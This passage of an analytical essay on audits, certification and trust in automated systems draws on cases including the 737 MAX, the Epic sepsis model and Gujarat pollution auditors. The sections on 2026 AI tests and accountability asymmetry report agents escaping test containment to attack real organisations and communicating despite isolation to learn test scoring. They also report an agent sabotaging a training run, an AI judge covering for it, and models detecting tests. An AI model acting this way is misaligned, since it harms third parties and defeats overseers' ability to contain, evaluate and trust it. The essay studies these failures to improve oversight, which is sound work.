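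In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns within Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and about the effect of faulty sensor data, the two factors that later brought the aircraft down. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, he did not relay these concerns to the FAA, and they did not lead to adequate changes in the design. In other cases, FAA specialists judged a Boeing design unsafe or contrary to the rules, and FAA managers overruled them. Both organisations therefore had the necessary expertise, but the people who had it worked for a company with a schedule to keep or for managers who sided with that company.

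Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The Department of Transportation OIG agreed that they had followed the established process, but found that the process gave too little guidance on adding new technology to an existing model. A certificate of compliance can therefore be accurate for a dangerous aircraft if the rules do not cover what makes it dangerous. A hospital faces the same risk when it reads that a sepsis alert meets every applicable standard.

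This does not mean that regulators should do all the checking themselves. Defenders of self-regulation cited by Shapiro point out that a company's own inspectors are always on site and know its risks better than outsiders do. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was struggling with limited engineering resources, so it would have needed many more engineers to replace Boeing's. The more pressing fault was that concerns raised by the delegated staff at Boeing might not reach the FAA.

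The aircraft was grounded for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS and gives the FAA a say over which of their employees may act on its behalf. Two months later the inspector general reported that the FAA's structure still did not ensure that those employees were independent enough. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, promised in a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) to push the FAA to implement the Act without delay. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general has since listed two as open, including one on updating the rule for changed aircraft models.

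### A sepsis score outside its maker's tests

Researchers found the faults of the Epic Sepsis Model without waiting for a crash. Epic, which sells electronic records systems to hospitals, developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and supplied it to hundreds of hospitals. A University of Michigan team then compared the model's scores with what had happened to their own hospital's patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

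Wong and colleagues studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%. One of their measures was discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would achieve 0.5 and perfect discrimination would be 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

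At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about one alert in eight was correct. The model flagged 33% of septic patients (its sensitivity) and missed the other 1,709. Many of the patients it flagged were already getting treatment. Only 183 of the 2,552 septic patients had both an alert and delayed antibiotics, and these were the patients the alert was most likely to help.

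Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as it expected customers to do before using it. Moving the threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the discrimination score of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on local records might have raised the score. In that case, a hospital could learn little from Epic's published figures about how the model would perform before it was retrained.

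The discrepancy could arise without Epic falsifying anything, because a vendor's good result can depend on which patients it chooses and how it defines the start of sepsis. The definition matters because doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and antibiotics, and a model that takes in those orders can appear to predict what the doctors already know. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they counted only scores from before doctors had shown any suspicion of sepsis, the model's ability to tell which patients would develop it was close to chance.

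In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of the start of sepsis and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. Outside criticism probably contributed, although Epic may have had other reasons. The Michigan results come from one hospital and an older version, so they do not show how well the new version works elsewhere.

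Wong and colleagues were able to find all this without the model's weights, using its scores, the patients' records and a definition of sepsis that Epic had not chosen. Many hospitals have the same material, yet the model was already in wide use when the team published its independent check. Each hospital could assume that Epic or another customer had checked the model, and a hospital that checked it alone would do all the work while every other customer shared the benefit.

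### Auditors in Gujarat

The 737 MAX and the sepsis model show how assurance can fail, but neither can show which reform would have helped. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit an environmental audit each year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, the arrangement that worried Shapiro. To check the audits, researchers had independent engineers measure the pollution again. Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did.

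These figures allow a rough estimate of f, the probability that an incapable system passes. If 59 plants in 100 exceed the limit and the auditors report 7, they have passed at least 52 of the 59 violators, so f is at least 0.88. An audit with an f that high gives the regulator hardly any information.

The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. About half kept the old system. For the rest, they changed several things at once:

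- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports had proved to be.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading complied with the limit. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. The experiment had not changed the legal limits or the penalties, so plants apparently cleaned up because the regulator was now more likely to learn of violations.

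Many of the same firms worked under both systems, so differences in their skill or honesty cannot explain the result. They knew how to measure smoke accurately and did so when it would no longer lose them business. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement. In 2015 Gujarat's pollution regulator adopted random assignment for its own audits.

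Measuring smoke is easier than assessing AI because a second engineer can repeat the measurement and compare the result with a limit already set by law. Evaluators of a sepsis alert can come close to this by counting correct warnings. A judgement that a general-purpose model is safe is much harder to repeat, because there is no agreed measurement and two competent evaluators may disagree for good reasons.

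### Faulty tests of AI in 2026

An honest evaluator can still give a wrong verdict if the test is defective. Companies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, to compare coding models. The model proposes a repair, and automatic tests determine whether it works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after programmers had screened out unsuitable problems. In February 2026 the company published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. The technology publication The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

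These defects distort the scores in opposite directions, because bad tests fail capable models while a model that has memorised the answer can pass without the skill. Adding a few points to the scores would not correct for both. The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for models, where one would expect more broken tests, so the share in the whole collection is probably lower. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since its own models were among those that had failed. The research organisation Epoch AI gave the finding some outside support when it rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

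The programmers who screened the problems in 2024 were checking the original benchmark, but they missed many of its faults. Smoke also does not change its behaviour when someone tests for it, whereas Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that capable models can increasingly detect a test and do so. They add that the evaluation organisation METR no longer considers testing before release sufficient on its own.

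Some safety tests in 2026 themselves caused harm. Companies tested whether a model could carry out cyberattacks by giving it practice targets in an environment that was supposed to be closed off. In July, the news agency Anadolu reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly.

The same month, OpenAI models in a test of this kind broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) rejects the claim that a model "went rogue". OpenAI had instructed the models to attempt advanced attacks, made them less inclined to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. The models kept working on their task outside the test environment, where it was no longer harmless.

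Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, worked out only on 20 July that its own models had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its records. On 26 August METR published an independent investigation, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also published a report.

These investigations changed the public account of the incident. DeBardeleben, who relied on sources from July, described a single agent that was looking for solutions to the test. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A company that knew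 only the first account might repair one agent's containment and overlook the communication between agents.

This is good evidence that outsiders can discover important facts even about complicated systems. It is weaker evidence that they can prevent harm, because METR began its investigation after the attack. METR presumably also needed OpenAI's cooperation to read the agents' messages, and a company with more to hide might have refused.

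### What an informative verdict needs

Hospitals can seldom measure how much more likely an auditor is to pass a capable system than an incapable one. They can more easily find out whether the auditor works under conditions that allow that difference to be large, and the cases suggest five such conditions.

**Access.** The auditor has to see evidence that could prove the claim false, which may be much less than all the evidence. Wong and colleagues disproved Epic's figures without examining the model's internals, whereas the FAA had legal authority over Boeing but lacked the simulator result that mattered most. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) points out that a third-party auditor can examine private information and vouch for a claim without publishing that information. This protects patients' records and trade secrets, but readers must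 rely on the auditor's choice of what to examine.

**Competence.** Auditors need to know which measurement bears on the claim and whether their instruments work. A team that checked Epic's arithmetic using Epic's own definition of sepsis would have confirmed a misleading figure for the performance of its sepsis prediction model.

**Independence.** In Gujarat, independence meant that plants could not choose their auditor or withhold the fee. Auditors can also lack independence because they share the blind spots of those they check. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an AI research agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it had the same objection. Nobody had paid the judge, so a rule about fees would not have changed its answer.

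**Consequences.** Avin and colleagues write that audits can contribute to trust only if failing one has meaningful consequences. Without them, a company can ignore a bad verdict and keep selling a product that the public now knows is dangerous. Consequences can also make verdicts less honest, since a company that could lose its licence has more reason to mislead or pressure the auditor. Avin and colleagues therefore want auditors to have strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns. In a draft survey quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 34% of the FAA employees who responded gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues do not report safety issues.

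**Checks on the checker.** Shapiro's spiral seems to require an endless series of guardians, each as busy as the last. The experience in Gujarat suggests that it can taper off quickly, because back-checkers need to repeat only a small sample of the work. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how small. Let G be what an auditor gains from a false pass, b the share of reports that someone checks again, d the probability that this second check catches a false pass, and L what the auditor loses if caught. Cheating does not pay if

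bdL > G

Suppose a false pass keeps a client worth $10,000, a back-check catches 80% of false passes, and an auditor who is caught loses a licence worth $200,000. Cheating becomes unprofitable once the share of reports back-checked exceeds 10,000 / (0.8 × 200,000), or 6.25%, about one in sixteen. If the auditor would lose only the $10,000 client, the expected loss is at most $8,000, so cheating is profitable even if someone checks every report. Paying auditors from a central pool reduces the incentive to cheat by lowering the gain from a false pass.

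The formula covers calculated cheating by auditors but not honest mistakes, which back-checks help correct by showing auditors where they went wrong. It also assumes that back-checkers are honest, so Shapiro is right that some trust remains. But trust in back-checkers is easier to justify than trust in an auditor whose whole income depends on the firm being audited, because back-checkers have a narrow task, no client to please and results that a third engineer could reproduce.

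Meeting one condition for a good audit does not make up for failing another. An independent expert who sees only the brochure learns little, and so does an auditor with full access who cannot interpret the records. A hospital told that a sepsis alert has passed an audit can reasonably ask what the auditor saw, who chose the test, who paid, what would have happened if the alert had failed, and whether anyone repeated part of the audit. If the vendor cannot answer these questions, its product may still be good, but the certificate is weak evidence of that.

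### Sanctions that do not reach the machine

All the consequences described so far fall on people and organisations. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that this creates a special problem when an AI system acts by itself. People who misuse authority may lose a job or a professional licence, or go to prison, and knowing this beforehand affects what they decide to do. An AI system has no career or reputation to lose. Engineers can retrain, restrict or switch off the system, but these are repairs, and the prospect of them does not deter it when it acts. He calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

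DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the program to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off a diagnostic, and so hide an error that the scientists need to know about. A human scientist who knowingly did this might face consequences later. The agent may be able to predict that the change will hide the error, but it has nothing at stake. Training can make the agent less likely to take the shortcut, which he considers valuable but distinct from accountability.

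One could object that the same is true of every machine, since nobody punishes an autopilot or a pacemaker. Courts and regulators hold the manufacturer and the user responsible, which gives them a reason to build and use the machine carefully. DeBardeleben considers this objection partly right and says that his argument depends on it, but he notes that liability usually takes effect after the harm. To prevent harm, he argues, the organisation has to turn its responsibility into controls that operate before the agent acts, such as narrow permissions, a way to undo changes, and approval by someone other than the agent that proposed them. He also wants auditors to examine long sequences of actions, because an agent could gradually extend its authority through steps that each look harmless.

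The reply seems stronger than he allows. MCAS had no stake in the flight either, and the remedy was to redesign it and change how the FAA supervised Boeing. Personal stakes also don't always make people act more safely. Boeing's employees had careers to protect, and so did the auditors in Gujarat, whose livelihood gave them a reason to report falsely until someone changed who paid them. An AI reviewer has no salary to lose, but Anthropic's experiments suggest it may overlook misconduct for other reasons.

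An AI agent differs from an autopilot in the range of things it can do. Engineers can list most of the ways MCAS might move the tail, but nobody at OpenAI had a list that included the attack on Hugging Face. A verdict based on tests therefore covers a smaller share of what an agent might do in use, so controls at the moment of action matter more. Like Bosch and colleagues, DeBardeleben would match these controls to the system's authority, but he would also match them to how hard its changes are to undo. He has not tested the controls he proposes.

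## Which parts of the operator model survive

Permissions and approval steps help only if somebody knows when to refuse. In Lee and See's model, that person is the operator, who watches the machine run, learns something about how it works, knows what it is for and takes over when it fails. When several organisations share responsibility for assuring a learned system, nobody does all of this. Some parts of the model still apply to a nurse responding to a sepsis alert, some now describe an assessor or a hospital committee, and some no longer describe anyone.

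### Performance, process and purpose

Information about performance survives best, because people can count failures without understanding a network. But one operator may see too few cases to judge how often a system fails. If a system fails in 1 of 10,000 cases, a nurse who sees 20 cases a day encounters a failure once every 500 days on average, and has about an even chance of going a year without one. A registry that pools the records of 200 such nurses covers 4,000 cases a day and records a failure every 2.5 days on average.

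The difference matters most when the system gets worse. If the failure rate doubles, the registry records about 24 failures in the next 30 days instead of the usual 12, an increase that would rarely happen by chance. The nurse sees a failure every 250 days on average instead of every 500, and she would need years to tell the change from bad luck.

These figures assume that nurses recognise and report every failure. If they report one in ten, the registry receives one report every 25 days. Many failures of a sepsis alert are hard to recognise, because a patient the alert missed may look like any other patient who became ill. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to certification, that it may need ways of measuring performance that organisations do not yet have.

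Pooling can also hide a local fault. Suppose 10 of the 200 nurses work on a ward where new laboratory equipment makes failures ten times as common. The registry's monthly total rises from 12 to about 17, which could well be chance, while that ward's own count rises from less than one to six. Somebody has to compare the wards to find the fault. Lee and See advised designers to show operators how a machine's past performance depended on the situation, and a good registry can record this far better than one person's memory.

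Knowledge of the process moves to assessors, who pass on only a verdict, so much of the knowledge's value is lost. An operator who knows that a controller works from a wrong setting can predict which way it will err next, whereas a nurse who knows only that an alert passed an audit cannot. People still want systems to be checked. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, asked people what they expected from seals of trust for AI. Participants wanted verification most, even though verification seals were the ones they understood least.

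With a learned network, even the assessors know only part of the process, and much of what they examine is how the developer chose the data, tested the model and controlled later changes. Duenser and Douglas use the term "procedural trust" for trust that relies on procedures and other formal systems to limit risk. They also cite the computer scientist Joshua Kroll's argument that a system's inscrutability comes partly from choices by the people who design and run it, including the decision that an opaque system was good enough for the job. An assessor can ask for the reasons behind that decision even if nobody can explain the weights. Good procedures can still produce a bad network, and an assessor who has checked only the procedures knows less about the alert than Lee and Moray's operators could learn about a pump.

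In the 2004 model, the operator needed to know what the designers intended. A system's purpose now also depends on how an organisation uses it. A vendor may have built the sepsis alert to find patients who need antibiotics, while the hospital also uses its scores to decide who gets a bed in intensive care. The vendor's description would then be true but of little use to a patient waiting for a bed. Duenser and Douglas point out that people affected by a system may understand its purpose differently from those who use it, so a patient can distrust a tool that her doctor trusts. According to Knowles and colleagues, people affected by an AI's decisions probably care less about how it works than about why it decided as it did.

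The grounds for trust depend on who or what is being trusted. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on whether they felt it supported them and treated them fairly. A patient who wonders why the hospital wants her score has a similar concern about the institution, and knowing the alert's error rate would not resolve it.

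This matters more for some systems than for others. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether the system seems ethical and sincere. They describe a preprint on 20 AI systems in which performance was the better indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. An assessor can check part of what moral trust depends on, such as what the developer trained the model to predict and what the hospital does with the result, but motives are much harder to certify.

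### Trust by category

Lee and See treated a machine's category as a secondary basis for trust, because the operator also had her own experience of the machine and could correct a bad guess. The nurse has little such experience and the patient has none, so their trust depends mostly on the category.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested how far a category alone can raise trust. In their first two experiments, with 128 and 232 people who mostly lived in Germany, participants imagined applying to a company that used an AI called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some of them saw a "trustworthy AI" label with a short explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, the plain label raised trust in the system's competence by about one point in the first experiment and two in the second. A version that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it further.

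The third experiment had 846 participants, recruited to represent the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised trust in competence by about 0.8 of a point, and the increase was similar whether the system judged job applications or recommended music. Participants who rated a labelled system also had less trust than other participants in the competence of another system without a label. Everyone received the same description of that other system, so its qualities cannot explain the difference.

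None of these systems existed, so participants had no track record to go on. The experiments measured what people said about imaginary products, which is weaker evidence than what they would do with real ones. The third experiment may also exaggerate the benefit of a label, because participants were told when a system had not received one, which could have lowered their trust in it.

Other studies have found smaller effects or none. In the experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, a seal generally did not increase participants' trust in an AI system unless they trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews further research, in which seals on online shops raised customers' trust but some studies of other labels found no effect. The paper also describes a "trust tipping point", above which a system already seems so trustworthy that a label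 does not increase trust further.

The label's issuer may explain part of the disagreement. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission group. Anyone who thinks well of the Commission might extend that opinion to the label and then to the system. Duenser and Douglas call this trust transfer. A judgement about certified systems then depends on a judgement about respectable institutions, and people can make both without any contact with the machine.

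Trust based on a system's category is fragile, as Lee and See warned, and easy to exploit. Everett and colleagues write that developers could misuse labels to win trust they have not earned, much as companies exaggerate how green their products are. Category-based trust survives the move from operators to institutions and becomes the main kind, but it is only as good as the procedure that decides which systems belong in the category.

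### Measuring trust in each party

If people can trust a system because they trust the issuer of its seal, a single question about "trust in AI" mixes up several attitudes. One participant interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label as a guide to a model's performance. Another wanted a central authority, so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

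Some researchers now measure trust in AI separately from trust in its makers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people how much they trusted AI companies, whether they trusted the makers of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. Separate questions asked about trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI, so someone can score high on trust in the technology and low on trust in its makers. The questions about companies cover purpose and competence, which are close to two of Lee and See's bases of trust, but they are about the provider instead of the machine.

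Two studies come closer to the patient's position, because their participants depended on an expert who might be using AI. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) had participants rate an advisor, the advisor's AI assistant and the two as a team. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) did the same for a technician in a medical setting. Participants answered the same three questions about each of these, including whether they could trust the information presented. In a separate question, participants in the second study said whether they would use the assistant or the pair again. Their answers were treated as a measure of intention, not trust, in line with Lee and See's chain from attitude to behaviour.

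In the medical study, the three answers about any one target agreed very closely (Cronbach's alpha was between 0.945 and 0.963, where 1 is the maximum). This is good evidence that the questions about the technician measure the same attitude. It does not show that people have separate attitudes to the technician and the AI, because someone who gave everything the same high score would also answer consistently.

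These studies leave out the assessor, which Wischnewski and colleagues included as the seal's issuer. A study of the sepsis alert would need separate ratings of the vendor, the assessor and the alert, and a way to change one while holding the others steady. Researchers could tell some participants that the assessor had approved several faulty products. If trust in the assessor fell but trust in the alert did not, the certificate had contributed little to trust in the alert. If both fell, participants had been relying on the assessor, and researchers would next need to find out whether the assessor deserved that trust.

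### People who cannot stop relying

For the patient, the loop between trust and reliance breaks in two places. Her distrust does not affect whether the alert runs because, as Knowles and colleagues write, people like her generally do not use AI intentionally, "nor are they in a position to disuse it". She also learns little about the alert from her experience, since she knows that she received antibiotics but not what would have happened without them.

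In Gao and Lee's model, when an operator cannot observe the automation, their belief about it drifts back to where it started. The patient is always in that position. If the same rule holds for her, her trust will come to reflect what she already thought of hospitals and computers, and won't change as the alert improves or deteriorates. Knowles and colleagues mention that people may try to regain some control by restricting access to their data, which in a hospital could mean going without treatment.

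An organisation can still act on the failures a nurse sees. If nurses report them, the committee can change its opinion of the alert and switch it off. But in the simulator the person who saw the failure also operated the control, whereas in the hospital a report has to pass from the nurse to a records office, an analyst and a committee, and it can get lost at any of these points. Dissatisfied patients can also put some pressure on the hospital, because people who lose trust in an algorithm may also lose trust in the organisation behind it, according to research that Knowles and colleagues cite. This pressure is much less useful than a failure report, because a hospital that notices a decline in its reputation learns that something is wrong but not that a particular alert is the cause.

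The nurse's feedback loop still works, but slowly. After several false alarms, she can give the next warning less weight. The hospital may still require her to respond to every warning, in which case her distrust shows only in how carefully she responds.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity of a certificate

Lee and See's terms for how well trust fits a machine also apply to trust in a certificate. Calibration transfers most easily. A reader's trust is well calibrated if certified systems do what she thinks the certificate promises, so an honest assessor can still cause overtrust by issuing a certificate that people misread.

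A pass or fail result has very low resolution. Suppose that capability is the share of cases a system handles correctly, and that an assessor passes any alert with a capability of at least 0.8. An alert at 0.81 gets the same certificate as one at 0.99, while one at 0.79 gets none. If alerts on the market are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, those that pass have an average capability of 0.9. A hospital that assumes 0.9 for every certified alert will be right on average, but it will overestimate or underestimate almost every individual alert.

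Grades or published scores would help, but more detail does not suit every reader. Some interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* worried that technical measurements on a label would overwhelm people or not interest them. An assessor could give the public a simple grade and give the hospital committee the figures behind it.

Functional specificity concerns what the certificate covers. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found in interviews that labels can ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about a model's performance are harder to address. A nurse who sees a data-protection seal on the screen might still take it as a sign that the alert is accurate. A certificate for the right property may also cover the wrong patients, for example if the assessor tested the alert on adults in emergency departments and the hospital runs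 it on a maternity ward. WIK's *Trust in data processing*, which is about seals for IT security, counted 49 seals and certificates that might be relevant to small and medium-sized companies. It warns that companies often have to do their own research to tell whether a particular seal meets their needs.

A certificate also confirms only that a system met the criteria on a certain date, so its temporal specificity depends on how often the assessor returns. Suppose an alert's capability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 overnight. An operator sees the failures, and her trust has a time constant of 5 days. If her trust was 0.9 before the fall, after 10 days it is

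0.6 + 0.3 × e^(−10/5) ≈ 0.64

An assessor who returns once a year will discover the change after about 182 days on average, if the change is equally likely to happen at any time of year. Until then, anyone who relies on the certificate alone keeps trusting the alert at 0.9. One way to compare the operator with the certificate reader is to add up each one's overtrust over time. This gives 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the operator and 0.3 × 182, or about 55, for the certificate reader, which is about 36 times as much.

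The operator does so well in this example because she sees the failures as they happen. At UC San Diego, however, a nurse saw about 20 alerts a year. If her trust had a time constant of five alerts, or about 91 days, it would still be 0.87 ten days after the fall. Her total overtrust would be about half that of someone who relied on the yearly certificate. A hospital that checked its own records every two weeks, as UC San Diego did, would wait an average of 7 days for the next check. It might need several checks to be sure of a decline, but if the system seldom alerts any one person, these checks are likely to detect the decline sooner than either the nurse or the auditor would.

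### Which failures each party can catch

People close to the machine are better placed to catch the failure in the delay example, as are people with many records in the rare-failure example. Each group can catch some failures but will probably miss others.

| Party | Well placed to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Frequent or obviously absurd errors; a patient unlike those the system is meant for | Rare failures; slow decline; patients the alert never flagged |
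| Hospital | Changes in its own data, software version or staffing; uses outside the certificate | Failures too rare to show up among its own patients |
| Registry | Rare failures that recur in many hospitals | Failures that nobody reports; local faults hidden in the total |
| Assessor | Faults that tests can bring out before use; false claims by the vendor | Changes after the audit; conditions missing from the tests |
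| Decision subject | Wrong facts about herself; harm that appears after she goes home | Any decision in which she does not know a system played a part |

These parties depend on each other more than the table shows. The registry can count only what nurses and patients report, so all of them may miss a failure that is both rare and hard to recognise. Suppose an alert regularly misses septic patients who take a certain heart drug, because the drug keeps their pulse low. Each nurse sees a patient get worse without warning, which is common enough that the nurse has no reason to report a failure. To find the pattern, somebody would have to check, across many hospitals, which patients the alert didn't flag were later diagnosed with sepsis, and think to sort them by the drugs they took.

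An assessor can look for such patterns on purpose. Lee and See describe operators who knowingly let a machine's performance suffer to learn how it behaves. On a ward this would endanger patients, but an assessor can run the alert on old records and feed it the cases it is most likely to get wrong. The assessor is therefore best able to find failures that have not yet appeared in use, provided the test records include the kinds of patients affected.

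### How much the person on the spot needs to know

If other parties can catch most failures, the nurse might not need to understand the alert at all. Knowles and Richards argued that institutions should make it possible for the public to live without technical knowledge of AI, and this could extend to the people who work with it. The idea has some support from experiments in which explanations seldom improved laypeople's decisions. In a few situations, the operator may not have time to use their judgement anyway, and Lee and See report a proposal to give automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions for this reason.

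An assessor approves a system for certain conditions, and somebody has to notice when those conditions no longer apply. The 737 MAX was certified, but its pilots did not know about the software they had to overcome. Official approval may also make people less careful. Everett and colleagues describe simulated flight tasks in which participants made more errors with an AI's recommendations than without them, which suggests that they felt less accountable when they could assign responsibility to the machine. People don't have to understand every system that affects them, but this is truer of a patient, who could do nothing with the knowledge, than of a nurse, who has to decide what to do next.

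A more modest requirement is that the operator can recognise when a system is outside its limits, which she can do without knowing how it works. In one study that Lee and See cite, training air traffic controllers in how the reliability of their decision aids varied with the situation made their trust more appropriate. In another, knowing that a display of other aircraft's predicted movements was only partly reliable helped pilots divide their attention between the predictions and the raw data. People also rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, presumably because they can allow for it.

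This works only if somebody can describe the limits in terms the operator can observe. A nurse can check whether a patient is under 18 or whether the latest blood test is more than 12 hours old. The software would have to warn her if a patient differs from the training records in some combination of 115 measurements, because she cannot see that herself. She also needs a good alternative to using the software. Wisniewski and colleagues define an appropriate decision by comparing the likely results of using the AI with those of doing without it. A nurse may know that the alert is unreliable for a certain patient and still do better to follow it if she has six other patients and no time to examine this one. Knowing the limits is most valuable to staff who can still recognise sepsis themselves.

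Others might say that the operator model was right all along but applies to the assessor instead of the operator. An assessor studies a system's performance, finds out what she can about its process and asks what it is for. Her opinion can be too favourable, too coarse or out of date, like an operator's. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) treats the accurate assessment of trustworthiness, which is the assessor's job, as a separate problem that comes before calibrated trust.

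The analytic route to trust in Lee and See's theory fits assessors better than operators. Lee and See doubted that people usually take this route, but an assessor has months to work, a laboratory, and no patient emergency to handle at the same time.

Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, but an assessor may lose nothing if the alert fails. In that case, her opinion of the alert is not trust in their sense. Her reputation and licence are at risk only if somebody discovers that her verdict was wrong. If she approves a dangerous alert and nobody traces the deaths to it, she may suffer no harm.

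If she weighs effort against risk as Moray's inattentive operators did, but a failure would harm patients rather than her, she is likely to check less than the patients would want. Some evidence suggests that people worry less about risks to others. Everett and colleagues cite research in which participants trusted self-driving cars more for others than for themselves.

The assessor also lacks the operator's feedback. An operator who trusts a bad controller soon sees the consequences, but an assessor may never learn how the alert performed after she delivered her verdict. The part of the model that explains how information shapes belief, including calibration, resolution and specificity, therefore applies to her, but the feedback loop between trust and reliance does not unless somebody builds a replacement. Registries could send each assessor the later record of every system she approved,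 so she could compare how often those systems performed well with how often she expected them to. Back-checks and penalties could replace some of the operator's vulnerability.

The nurse still needs to know the alert's limits herself, but she sees too few warnings to discover them. Somebody with enough records and time has to find them and write them down in a form she can use at the bedside. If an assessor reports that the alert passed but often misses patients on a certain heart drug, the nurse has a reason to look twice at a patient whose pulse stays low, which a report of the pass alone would not give her.
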